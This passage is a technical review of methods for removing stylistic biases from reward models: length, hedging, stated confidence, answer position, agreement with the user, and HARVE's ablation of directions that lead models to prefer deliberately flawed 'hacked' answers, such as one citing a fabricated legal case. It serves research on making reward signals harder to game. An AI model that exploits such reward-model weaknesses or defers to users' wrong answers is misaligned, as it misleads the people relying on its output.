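Cov(r', L) = Cov(r, L) − (w·v) Cov(v·h, L)

Longer responses lie further along v, so Cov(v·h, L) is positive. In a model that penalises length, w·v is negative, and subtracting a negative product raises the total. With invented values of 0.4 for Cov(r, L), −0.2 for w·v and 0.5 for Cov(v·h, L), the covariance rises from 0.4 to 0.5. (The formula is for ordinary covariance, but rank correlations will usually move in the same direction.)

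LEACE would have removed all covariance with length on the data it was fitted to, whatever caused that covariance. Ablating v removes only the contribution of one direction, which Fein and colleagues found by comparing long and short versions of the same correct solution. The remaining association could reflect a length bias along other directions. It could also be legitimate if the benchmark's longer responses are better, or if they come from prompts where all the answers score well. A rise in this correlation is therefore not evidence that the edit failed.

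A pooled correlation, which mixes responses to different prompts, can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a 20-word answer to a yes-or-no question a score of 1.0 and a 40-word answer a score of 0.9. For another prompt, it gives a 500-word essay a score of 3.0 and a 700-word essay a score of 2.8. The shorter response scores higher on each prompt, but length and score are positively correlated across all four responses.

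Bradley–Terry training permits this because it depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the rankings within that prompt unchanged, so best-of-N choices stay the same, but pooled results can change a great deal. The paper subtracted from each score the reward model's average score on separate reference answers to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of responses in a pool covering 378 prompts. Across six reward models, this replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses and lowered the selection's average helpfulness rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0–4 scale.

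The pooled correlation affects what developers keep when they use the scores to filter a dataset across many prompts, but only the within-prompt correlation affects their choice among answers to one prompt, as in best-of-N selection.

### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Fein and colleagues tested the edit under best-of-64 selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated the 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. For AlpacaEval, they computed a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, and tested it on the other 512. For GSM8K, they fitted the direction on 512 problems and tested it on 807 others.

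On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the response the edited reward model picked with the one the unedited model picked. The win rate is adjusted for differences in length, and 50% means the edit made no difference. On GSM8K, accuracy is the share of picked responses that are correct.

| | AlpacaEval, within-prompt correlation | AlpacaEval, win rate after edit | GSM8K, within-prompt correlation | GSM8K, accuracy |
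|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8% → 65.7% |

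On AlpacaEval, the within-prompt correlation moved towards zero in all five models, and its average size fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The score-correction method that Fein and colleagues used for comparison nearly eliminated the pooled correlation but left larger within-prompt correlations.

DeBERTa's results confirm that its length preference was a shortcut that helped only when the test was built to make the longer answer correct. Ablation lowered its accuracy by 37.1 points on the verbose maths answers, which were built this way, but removing a length direction raised its accuracy by 3.6 points when it had to choose among 64 natural attempts.

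The newer models gained almost nothing on GSM8K. The mean over all five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but without DeBERTa it stayed at 69.4%. The newer models' scores had hardly depended on length within these sets of responses, so the edit had little to correct. The penalty that greatly reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on the rewritten solutions seems to matter little when no response has been deliberately padded.

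On AlpacaEval, the three Skywork models mildly preferred longer responses, and their edited versions won slightly more than half of the comparisons. AllenAI-Llama-8B mildly preferred shorter responses, and its edited version won only 46.2%. It also lost the most accuracy of the strong models on RewardBench 2. The two results come from different length directions, one fitted to maths solutions and the other to everyday instructions, which makes it more plausible that length and quality are entangled in this model.

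The evidence is not conclusive. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) interpret the 46.2% as a sign that the correction failed, either by removing too much or by shifting the model's preference to another unwanted feature. They also warn that the adjusted win rate still responds to length, so a model could lose comparisons just because its picks became longer or shorter.

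They suggest varying the strength of the correction to find out what went wrong. If removing a fraction of the component gives better results than leaving the model unedited, full removal took out too much. If no fraction helps, the component carried useful information. Fein and colleagues always removed the length component in full, so the cause of AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss remains unknown.

RewardBench 2 scores did not reliably predict these outcomes. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 selection results across 113 reward models, but a correlation across models may not hold when a single model is edited. After the edit, DeBERTa scored lower on the benchmark but did better in both best-of-64 tests.

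### Hedging, confidence and answer position

Hedging can be erased with little apparent loss. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", and used the difference of means as the hedging direction. They tested removing it on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Before the removal, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points, depending on the model. Afterward, the effect of hedging ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain.

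The edit also made Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct or hedged wording a useful signal of whether it had ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model originally preferred the direct wording of a correct answer to a hedged one on 99.7% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it had got wrong. After ablation, these figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so it now usually preferred the hedged wording on questions it had got wrong.

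Removing the direction changed the four newer models' RewardBench 2 scores by at most 0.6 points, so the preference for direct wording had contributed little to their accuracy there. The edit did reverse 257 rankings. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as expressing more uncertainty than the previously preferred ones (3.29 against 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 10). Removing the direction therefore also affects rankings of text that looks nothing like the two template sentences.

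Stated confidence was more delicate. Here, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence on questions where it ranks the correct answer first, and low confidence elsewhere. They measured calibration as the rank correlation between the preferred confidence and the model's own correctness, and varied the strength α of the ablation:

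h' = h − α(v·h)v

They applied this to three directions, one for each confidence level. At α = 0.5, half of each component remains. At α = 1.5, each component changes sign, so a bonus for high confidence becomes a penalty.

| | Before | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
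| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Fully removing the confidence directions more than doubled the calibration of Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut that of the two Llama-based models by more than half. These two had the best calibration before removal, and their confidence directions evidently encoded some of the model's uncertainty as well as its preference for confident wording. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, removing half the component worked better than removing all or none of it, so its confidence directions contained both bias and useful information.

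Removing the confidence directions left Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 89.4%, even though full removal eliminated nearly two thirds of its calibration. Unchanged accuracy shows that an edit removed little that the benchmark rewards, but the model may still have lost something valuable.

Answer position is less a matter of style, but removing its directions helped much more where the original bias was large. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across the four positions of the correct option. Removing the position directions reduced it to 4.3. In the newer models, where the bias was smaller, the same edit never reduced the standard deviation by as much as three points on any dataset and sometimes increased it slightly.

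### Agreement with the user

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove without harm. Fein and colleagues added a sentence to each question in which the user suggests an answer. They built the direction from responses that agreed with the suggestion and responses that gave another answer, then measured harmful and helpful agreement. Agreement is harmful when the reward model would have ranked the right answer first without the suggestion but follows the user's wrong one. It is helpful when the user's correct suggestion leads the model to the right answer after it would otherwise have been wrong.

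For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the most agreeable of the newer models, ablation had these effects:

| | Harmful agreement | Helpful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| PlausibleQA | 26.5% → 23.2% | 70.1% → 27.5% |
| BigBench | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

Helpful agreement fell much more than harmful agreement on every dataset. On the maths questions, harmful agreement rose while helpful agreement fell to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On these questions, the edit may have damaged the model's ability to rank the options rather than only making it less deferential.

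The other models show a similar but usually milder trade-off. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0% and helpful agreement fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. This trade-off might be acceptable if users were usually wrong, but a correct suggestion is evidence about the answer, and the edited model can no longer make good use of it.

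A further INLP test suggests why harmful and helpful agreement are hard to separate. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish them had AUROCs between 0.491 and 0.771, compared with 0.837 to 1.000 for length. The hidden state encodes agreement with the user, but only weakly encodes, in linear form, whether the user is right. Removing the common direction therefore affects both kinds of agreement. Fein and colleagues could find a length direction distinct from correctness because the concise and verbose solutions were both correct. Whether an agreeing response is right depends on the user's suggestion, which no single direction captures.

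### The style of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models give higher rewards to text typical of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses from a preference dataset and calculated how likely each one was under ten language models. A response counts as typical of one model if its likelihood per byte is higher under that model than the median under the others. They correlated this measure with the reward.

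The correlations were weak on average, with a mean absolute value between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. However, all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork-Llama-8B gave lower scores to text typical of the two older Llama 2 chat models, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.21.

Fein and colleagues regard this as contamination by familiar writing styles. They argue that a simple linear edit cannot remove it because the signal is mixed with content, but their INLP results give limited support to that view. Classifiers separated the style groups with AUROCs of 0.659 to 0.850 before the edit and 0.534 to 0.621 after one direction was removed. This resembles the pattern for answer position, which they class as removable.

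The correlations also don't hold quality constant. Text that is likely under a newer model may be better than text that is likely under an older one, and reward models could then be right to prefer it. The maths triplets avoided this problem for length by comparing two versions of the same correct solution. A comparable test for model style would need different language models to express the same content, so that only style could affect a reward model's accuracy.

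## Removing a style direction and a reward-hacking direction from eight reward models

Fein and colleagues changed the length of correct answers without changing their correctness. *HARVE*, published in June 2026, instead uses test pairs of roughly equal length in which one answer contains a deliberate flaw. It compares two edits to the reward head, one that removes style and one that removes whatever led the model to prefer the flawed answers.

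### Flawed answers that look like sound ones

The pairs come from RewardHackBench, a benchmark that HARVE's developers built. Each of its 1,203 pairs has a sound answer and a "hacked" one, which is meant to match the sound answer's length, structure and tone but introduce a single flaw. Of these pairs, 784 contain mostly legal answers and cover eight kinds of flaw. The other 419 cover five general kinds and come from LLMBar, an older test of whether a judge notices when a fluent answer fails to follow the instruction.

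In one example, a tenant with broken heating and mould has paid a month's rent into escrow and now faces eviction. The sound answer sets out the tenant's defences. The hacked answer gives much the same advice but cites a fabricated Pennsylvania case. Other hacked answers leave out one element of a legal test, put the burden of proof on the wrong party, or delete words such as "likely" so the conclusion sounds certain. In one subcategory, the hacked answer reaches the right legal conclusion but in heavier legalese, so the label there is a judgement about style.

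In every legal subcategory, hacked answers average between 0.995 and 1.056 times as many words as the sound ones. But reward models process tokens, and answers padded with extra citations are 28 to 43 tokens longer despite having the same number of words, probably because a case citation splits into many tokens.

### A direction built from the model's mistakes

HARVE edits each reward model separately:

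1. Score 157 training pairs and choose the three or four legal subcategories on which the model does worst. These are its targets.
2. In each target subcategory, compute a unit vector v, the average shift from sound to hacked answer over the pairs that fooled the model (those in which it scored the hacked answer higher).
3. Subtract from the reward head its component in the subspace that these directions span, multiplied by a strength α.

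For a single direction, the third step is

w' = w − α(w·v)v

Setting α = 1 is the same as ablating v from the final hidden states, and setting it above 1 turns a bonus for v into a penalty. HARVE can correct only flaws that someone has already collected examples of. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) later tried to relax this limitation in *BiasReducer*.

The directions are based on little data. Each target subcategory has about 20 training pairs, and the model got an average of nine of them wrong. Four of the 31 directions come from three pairs each.

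Keeping only the fooled pairs raises the average cosine between v and the reward head from −0.05 to +0.24. This rise follows from the selection, since a direction averaged from fooled pairs always points partly along the head. *HARVE* instead takes it as a sign that fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards.

Filtering reversed the sign of the cosine for InternLM2-1.8B on answers that replace legal advice with disclaimers. Over all 20 pairs the cosine was −0.54, so on average the model scored the real advice clearly higher. The direction computed from only the eight pairs where it scored the disclaimers higher had a cosine of +0.28. GRM-3B gives better evidence of a real weakness, on answers stripped of their hedges. It scored the stripped answer higher in all 20 pairs, so the filter discarded nothing, and the cosine was 0.33 even without filtering.

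With one target subcategory, HARVE's edit resembles a perceptron update. A perceptron changes its weights only when it makes a mistake, by subtracting the example it wrongly scored too high. HARVE likewise subtracts a multiple of the average mistake from the reward head. The edit needs no gradients, but it amounts to one large training step on the head, with α setting the step size.

That makes the choice of baselines important. HARVE's developers compared it with light fine-tuning on the same 157 pairs plus 471 or 785 general preference pairs. HARVE beat the better of the two by an average of 13.7 points on the target subcategories. But the fine-tuning trained small add-on matrices inside the network and kept the reward head frozen. The closest baseline would be retraining the head alone. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes the idea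 behind that method, which is that a model that relies on a shortcut has often learned the right features too, and only its last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether HARVE's advantage comes from finding the right directions or just from changing the head.

### Splitting the direction into style and remainder

To measure how much of each hacking direction is style, HARVE sorts sound answers from outside the target subcategories by token count. The style direction s is the difference between the means of the longest and shortest quarters.

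Both groups contain only sound answers, so s does not contrast right with wrong. But the long and short answers respond to different questions, so s may also reflect topic or thoroughness. *HARVE* describes s as a cluster of length, elaboration, vocabulary and confidence rather than length itself, because position along s has an average correlation of only 0.20 with the difference in token count within the test pairs. This is weak evidence, since the pairs were built to match in length and the difference therefore varies little. For the answers with made-up sources, which were about 40 tokens longer than the sound ones, the correlation was 0.74 in one model and 0.60 in another.

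Each hacking direction then splits into two perpendicular parts:

v = c s + n

Here c is the cosine between v and s, and n is the remainder. The developers removed s alone, the remainders alone, or the whole hacking directions, and measured accuracy on the target subcategories. The last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| | Overlap with style, c | Accuracy before | Style removed | Remainder removed | Whole removed |
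|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.51 | 52.16% | −3.99 | +5.95 | +27.89 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.65 | 58.93% | −15.36 | +3.93 | +19.64 |
| GRM-3B | 0.46 | 45.70% | +8.58 | +2.80 | +27.26 |
| Skywork-Llama-3B | 0.44 | 73.89% | +1.09 | +6.93 | +10.91 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 67.97% | +3.52 | +5.14 | +13.00 |
| FsfairX-8B | 0.27 | 58.21% | −2.05 | +7.66 | +13.77 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 65.98% | +1.36 | +1.80 | +12.24 |
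| InternLM2-20B | 0.17 | 73.26% | +0.36 | +8.34 | +8.68 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 62.01% | −0.81 | +5.32 | +16.67 |

Removing style alone left average accuracy almost unchanged, but InternLM2-1.8B lost 15 points and another model gained nearly 9. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the mean change is +1.3 points. Some of the smaller changes are close to noise, such as InternLM2-20B's 0.36-point gain, which is about one pair in 280.

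The gains from the two partial edits add up to 4.5 points, compared with 16.7 from removing the whole direction. *HARVE* calls this effect "super-additive" and concludes that reward hacking comes from interacting directions rather than from separate biases towards style and towards each kind of flaw.

### A gain larger than its parts, without interaction

A linear reward head can't make two directions interact in the score, because it only adds up their contributions. On the average fooled training pair, the hidden state moves some distance D along v from the sound answer to the hacked one, which gives the hacked answer a lead of

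D(w·v) = D c(w·s) + D(w·n)

Removing style eliminates the first term, removing the remainder eliminates the second, and removing the whole direction eliminates both. So for this average pair, the effects of removing style and removing the remainder on the margin add up exactly to the effect of removing the whole direction.

Accuracy doesn't add in the same way, because it records only which answer comes first. In an invented pair, style gives the hacked answer 0.6 points and the remainder gives it 0.4, while everything else in the score favours the sound answer by 0.3:

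| Edit | Hacked answer's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| Style removed | 0.1 |
| Remainder removed | 0.3 |
| Whole removed | −0.3 |

Neither partial edit changes the ranking, but removing the whole direction corrects it. Many such pairs would produce a super-additive gain in accuracy without any interaction.

This explanation also predicts roughly how large the gain should be. Removing v makes w'·v zero, so the average fooled training pair becomes a tie. If the other fooled pairs scatter evenly around that tie, about half of them should flip to the right order. The models started at 62.0%, so flipping half of their mistakes would add 19.0 points, provided that no correct ranking went wrong. The measured gain was 16.7 points. For GRM-3B, the predicted gain was 27.2 points and the measured gain was 27.3. The prediction was furthest off for FsfairX, which gained 13.8 points instead of 20.9.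 Some shortfall is expected when the directions come from so few pairs.

The edits also delete different numbers of directions from the reward head. Removing style deletes one, while each of the other two edits deletes three or four. The number of directions can't explain why removing the remainders does so much less than removing the whole hacking directions. The filter can, because the whole directions average pairs that the model got wrong and so have to line up with the head. s and n don't have to line up with it, so removing either one may barely change what the head rewards, or may remove a penalty that was lowering the scores of hacked answers.

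When v and s overlap more, there is generally a larger gap between the gain from removing all of v and the total gain from removing its parts separately. In InternLM2-20B, where the overlap is 0.17, removing the parts separately gains a total of 8.70 points, and removing all of v gains 8.68. In InternLM2-1.8B, where the overlap is 0.65, the gap is 31 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between overlap and gap is about 0.8. Geometry could explain this pattern, since when v barely overlaps with s, v is nearly all remainder, and removing the remainder is nearly the same edit as removing all of v. RM-Mistral fits less well. Its overlap is only 0.20, but removing all of v gained 7.9 points more than removing the remainder.

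Removing v also differs from making both partial edits at once, which would delete the whole plane spanned by s and n. Removing v deletes only one direction in that plane. A fourth edit that deleted both parts would have helped to distinguish an interaction between them from an effect of the geometry, as would comparing edits that remove equal amounts of the head.

### The model that needed its style direction

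Removing the style direction also lowered InternLM2-1.8B's accuracy on other flaws, with a drop of 11.16 points from 89.66% on non-target subcategories. None of the other seven models lost more than 0.01 points on these subcategories. Six of them gained accuracy, and four of those gained at least as much as they did from removing the whole hacking direction.

The published angles show that the head of InternLM2-1.8B does reward style. One of its hacking directions, from answers that bend their reasoning towards what the user wants, has a cosine of 0.695 with the head and 0.841 with s. Two vectors that both lie close to a third can't lie far from each other, so the cosine between the head and s is at least

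0.695 × 0.841 − √(1 − 0.695²) × √(1 − 0.841²) ≈ 0.20

A random direction in this model's 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Removing s therefore takes out a substantial part of what the head uses.

Accuracy fell, so the reward for style must have favoured the sound answer more often than the hacked one. If it had been a shortcut that favoured polished but flawed answers, removing it should have raised accuracy. Raw length is unlikely to be the reason, because the hacked answers in this model's target subcategories were only about five tokens shorter on average. Elaboration is a better candidate, because an answer that omits an element of a legal test, or offers disclaimers in place of advice, is less developed than the sound answer and worse for that reason. If so, the edit removed real quality signal that the model had stored along the same direction as style. Measuring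 accuracy for each subcategory after the edit would test this, since the losses should concentrate where the hacked answer leaves something out.

In GRM-3B, by contrast, removing style alone raised accuracy by 8.58 points on the target subcategories and by 3.96 on the others, so its reward for style had mostly helped the flawed answers. A direction built the same way, from long sound answers minus short ones, was useful in one reward model and harmful in another.

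### Trade-off curves over the strength

The decomposition test removed each direction once, but HARVE's main results use a different strength for each model. If δ is the part of a response's lead m that comes from the hacking direction, an edit of strength α changes the lead to

m' = m − αδ

Each pair can change order only once, at α = m/δ. In the invented pair above, the hacked answer leads by 0.7 and gets 1.0 from the hacking direction, so the model ranks the pair correctly once α exceeds 0.7. A sound answer that leads by 1.5, with 1.0 of that lead coming from the same direction, falls behind once α exceeds 1.5. Raising α therefore tends to correct existing mistakes before it creates new ones.

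As α increased from 0 to 3, accuracy on RewardHackBench generally rose at first, but large values eventually lowered accuracy there or on RM-Bench Hard. HARVE uses a compromise value of α for each model. At these values, accuracy on the target subcategories rose by an average of 21.1 points, with gains ranging from 10.5 points for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B to 32.3 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

The effect on other flaws is less clear. *HARVE* states in its text that accuracy on non-target subcategories rose for all eight models, but its main results table shows drops for three. In the decomposition test, removing the directions entirely raised non-target accuracy in every model, by 0.67 to 3.95 points, so the removal strengths chosen for the main results may explain the drops.

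The abstract reports an average gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench Hard, which does not match the mean of the table's rows. An average would be a poor guide anyway because RM-Mistral gained 20.65 points, which alone adds 2.6 points to a mean over eight models. RM-Mistral also had an unusually strong style bias to correct, scoring 88.6% on Easy, 67.1% on Normal and 34.9% on Hard when Liu and colleagues tested it in 2024. Adding 20.65 points to that Hard score would still leave it below the Normal score, so the edit probably reduced the bias without reversing it.

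GRM-3B did worse on mathematics, where its Hard accuracy fell from 36.23% to 28.86%, or about 117 more wrong rankings across 529 prompts with three Hard comparisons each. The legal hacking directions probably overlapped with something the model used to judge mathematics. For example, one of them came from answers that state their conclusions without hedging, which is a fault in legal advice but normal in a correct proof or calculation. Losing a style shortcut can't explain the fall, because a preference for elaborate answers can only lower accuracy on this split. The edit could instead have removed a penalty on elaborate answers, but the model probably had little such penalty, since it already picked the wrong, more elaborate answer in 64% of comparisons.

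### Why Hard accuracy needs the other two splits

*HARVE* reports only the Hard split of RM-Bench, and its developers consulted RM-Bench when they chose α, so these results are not fully independent of the tuning. A gain on Hard can also come from a model that has merely started to prefer plain answers. Three other corrections, with results for all three splits, show how different the outcomes can be:

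| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, score corrected for length | 88.4% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 74.1% | 49.8% → 80.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, format direction subtracted | 88.9% → 20.8% | 74.9% → 54.0% | 47.3% → 81.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, retrained on reweighted pairs | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

Shinoda and colleagues tested the first correction on a reward model that HARVE also edited. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the second on an earlier version of another model that HARVE edited. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) carried out the third in *Patterning in Practice*.

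The first two corrections, to FsfairX and the Skywork model, gave almost the same Hard accuracy, about 80%. FsfairX kept nearly all its accuracy on Normal, where style can't help, while the Skywork model's fell close to chance. Both models came to score plainer answers higher, but the Skywork model also lost most of its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Sun and colleagues attribute that collapse to entanglement between format and quality, but their edit was harsher than an ablation. They averaged the difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain versions of the same responses, then subtracted it from every hidden state at several layers, whether or not the response contained formatting. Subtracting a fixed vector from both responses' hidden states at the final layer would leave every ranking unchanged, so the damage must have arisen because later layers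 processed states that the edit had shifted away from those they were trained on.

HARVE changes only the head, so it can't do damage of that kind. It can still remove quality signal, as the maths results for GRM-3B suggest. Accuracy on the Normal split would show how often this happens.

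## Suppressing style neurons compared with correcting the score for length

The edits described so far mostly act on the final hidden state or the reward head. Shinoda and colleagues instead intervene inside the network. Their method, causal intervention for reward models (CIRM), finds individual neurons whose activity follows a stylistic feature and holds that activity constant while the model scores a response. They compared it with two corrections that adjust only the score. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character, and the other subtracts the score that a regression predicts from length.

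### Holding style neurons constant

Write the score as r(x, m), where x is the prompt and response together and m is the activity of the style neurons. Normally x determines m as well, so the margin between two responses is

r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

In causal inference this is the total effect of swapping one response for the other, because the swap changes the score both directly and through the style neurons. CIRM instead estimates the controlled direct effect, which gives the neurons the same values m* for both responses:

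r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

The result should show how the responses would compare if their styles were equal. Shinoda and colleagues set m* to each neuron's median activation over 500 RewardBench examples. They also tried setting the neurons to zero and replacing one response's activations with the other's, but medians worked best on the benchmarks.

The choice of m* could matter because most of CIRM's neurons lie much earlier than the final hidden state. Later layers process the value each neuron is set to, so an unusual value could distort the rest of the computation. If the neurons were entries of the final hidden state, the edit would amount to ablation along single coordinates, and changing m* would only add the same constant to both scores through a linear head.

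In the autumn-leaves example, CIRM lowered FsfairX's score to −3.1250 for the false answer and −3.0625 for the correct one, which put the correct answer first.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on which neurons are chosen. Any influence of style that reaches the score through other neurons remains in the "direct" effect, and holding the chosen neurons constant also removes any information about quality that they carry.

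### Which neurons CIRM edits, and where they lie

For every neuron, Shinoda and colleagues compute the rank correlation between its activity at the last token and each of five features: characters, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold markers. For each feature, they select the k neurons with the most positive correlations and the k with the most negative. They choose k separately for each feature from seven values ranging from 50 to 5,000, which gives 16,807 possible combinations. They use an automated search to try 100 of these on the same 500 examples.

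The search selected 1,900 neurons in FsfairX, or 0.085% of the total. In the other model tested, GRM-2B, a smaller reward model built on Gemma 2, it selected 21,500, or 1.7%, and 93% of those were for length and paragraph breaks.

In both models the neurons most correlated with style lie mainly in early layers. The exception is word overlap in FsfairX, and Shinoda and colleagues suspect that summarisation examples in its training data are the reason. Most length neurons belong to the query projections, which help determine which earlier tokens the last token draws information from. Neurons for the other features often lie in the feed-forward layers.

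Sun and colleagues also located formatting early in the network, using sparse autoencoders, which represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Most of the features that distinguished their matched Markdown and plain texts were in layers 1 to 3. But they searched only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders reconstructed later ones poorly.

Correlation with style is a weak criterion for choosing which neurons to edit. A neuron's activation can correlate closely with length without affecting the score, in which case holding it constant changes nothing. RewardBench responses also differ in content, so a neuron that correlates with length may be responding to thoroughness instead. Sun and colleagues largely avoid this second problem by using matched texts.

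### A penalty and a regression

The length penalty is r' = r − 0.001 × (number of characters), so 500 extra characters lower the score by half a point in any model. Reward models use very different scales, though. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty left the rank correlation between score and length at 0.31 for Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores run from roughly −1,000 to 1,000. Another model started with almost no correlation, −0.04, and the penalty moved it to −0.30.

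Their alternative estimates the correction from the model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, then estimate the bias by locally weighted regression:

1. For each response, find its nearest neighbours in length, up to a fixed fraction of the dataset.
2. Weight each neighbour by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its distance in length and D is the distance to the furthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway out has a weight of 0.67.
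3. Fit a straight line of score on length to the weighted neighbours, and take its value at the response's own length. Repeating this for every response traces a curve.
4. Reduce the weight of responses whose scores lie far from the curve, so that outliers matter less, and fit again. Huang and colleagues do this three times on their larger datasets.
5. Subtract the curve from the scores.

The procedure needs neither access to the network nor quality labels, and it corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023.

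This is close to LEACE with a frozen head, except that Huang and colleagues use the actual length and allow the curve to be nonlinear. It has the same drawback when quality and length are correlated, and in the worked example it also leaves q − 0.5l. They rule this out by assuming that the true difference in quality averages zero whatever the lengths of the two responses. They recognise that this assumption can fail, and offer a constant γ that scales how much of the curve to subtract.

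The curve also pools responses to different prompts. On AlpacaEval, Lamparth and colleagues found that the regression cut the average pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 but raised the within-prompt correlation, which governs best-of-N selection, from 0.103 to 0.116.

### How an average hides a swap

Shinoda and colleagues ran all three corrections on RM-Bench. The last column of the table is a calculation from their results, explained below.

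| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Style bonus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.43% | 75.74% | 49.82% | 71.33% | – |
| with penalty | 82.39% | 77.11% | 59.55% | 73.02% | 43% |
| with regression | 59.64% | 74.13% | 80.07% | 71.28% | 150% |
| with CIRM | 88.95% | 75.74% | 49.04% | 71.24% | −4% |
| GRM-2B | 86.68% | 71.47% | 45.68% | 67.95% | – |
| with penalty | 84.00% | 71.56% | 51.25% | 68.94% | 21% |
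| with regression | 69.52% | 70.20% | 66.96% | 68.89% | 94% |
| with CIRM | 86.18% | 71.87% | 47.59% | 68.55% | 6% |

Regression changed FsfairX's overall accuracy by only 0.05 points, but accuracy fell by 28.8 points on Easy and rose by 30.3 on Hard. The correction turned a model that favours elaborate answers into one that favours plain ones, and the overall score does not show this change.

If the correct response leads by g on content and the more elaborate response gets a bonus of s, the margin is g + s on an Easy pair and g − s on a Hard pair. Subtracting s from the more elaborate response's score makes the two margins equal. Subtracting 2s swaps them, and because the benchmark is symmetric, average accuracy does not change.

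If g is normally distributed, each accuracy corresponds to a number of standard deviations, and half the difference between Easy and Hard gives the size of the bonus. For FsfairX, the bonus was about 0.60 standard deviations before the regression and −0.30 after it. The regression therefore removed one and a half times the original bonus. By the same calculation, a correction that removed exactly the bonus would have raised the overall score by only about two points, so the overall score is a poor measure even of a perfect correction. (Some of the "bonus" is probably legitimate, because the concise versions leave out information.)

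The overshoot in FsfairX may come from pooling across prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the pooled curve rises more steeply with length than scores do within a single prompt, so subtracting it removes too much. In GRM-2B, the regression removed almost exactly the right amount, but accuracy on Normal fell by 1.3 points.

The length penalty gave FsfairX the best overall score and raised its Normal accuracy by 1.4 points. Part of the gain in Normal accuracy could come from a shortcut, preferring shorter answers. Normal pairs match in style but not exactly in length. Liu and colleagues report that in chat the detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, so a length penalty favours the correct ones.

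Wang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar swap. They reweighted training pairs to target lower accuracy on Easy and higher accuracy on Hard, and the overall score fell by only 0.4 points. A second version, whose target treated each domain separately, gained 1.7 points overall. But it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 1.4 for the first, so which version is better depends on the benchmark.

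Overall scores are also hard to compare between studies. Liu and colleagues measured 67.0% for unedited FsfairX, 4.3 points below the figure from Shinoda and colleagues. No correction in the table changes the overall score by that much.

### Why regression gained accuracy on RewardBench

The regression that left FsfairX's RM-Bench average unchanged raised its accuracy on the first RewardBench by 3.4 points. Shinoda and colleagues again split the pairs, this time by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter than the rejected one.

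| | All | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 86.68% | 95.14% | 77.93% |
| with penalty | 89.67% | 93.45% | 85.12% |
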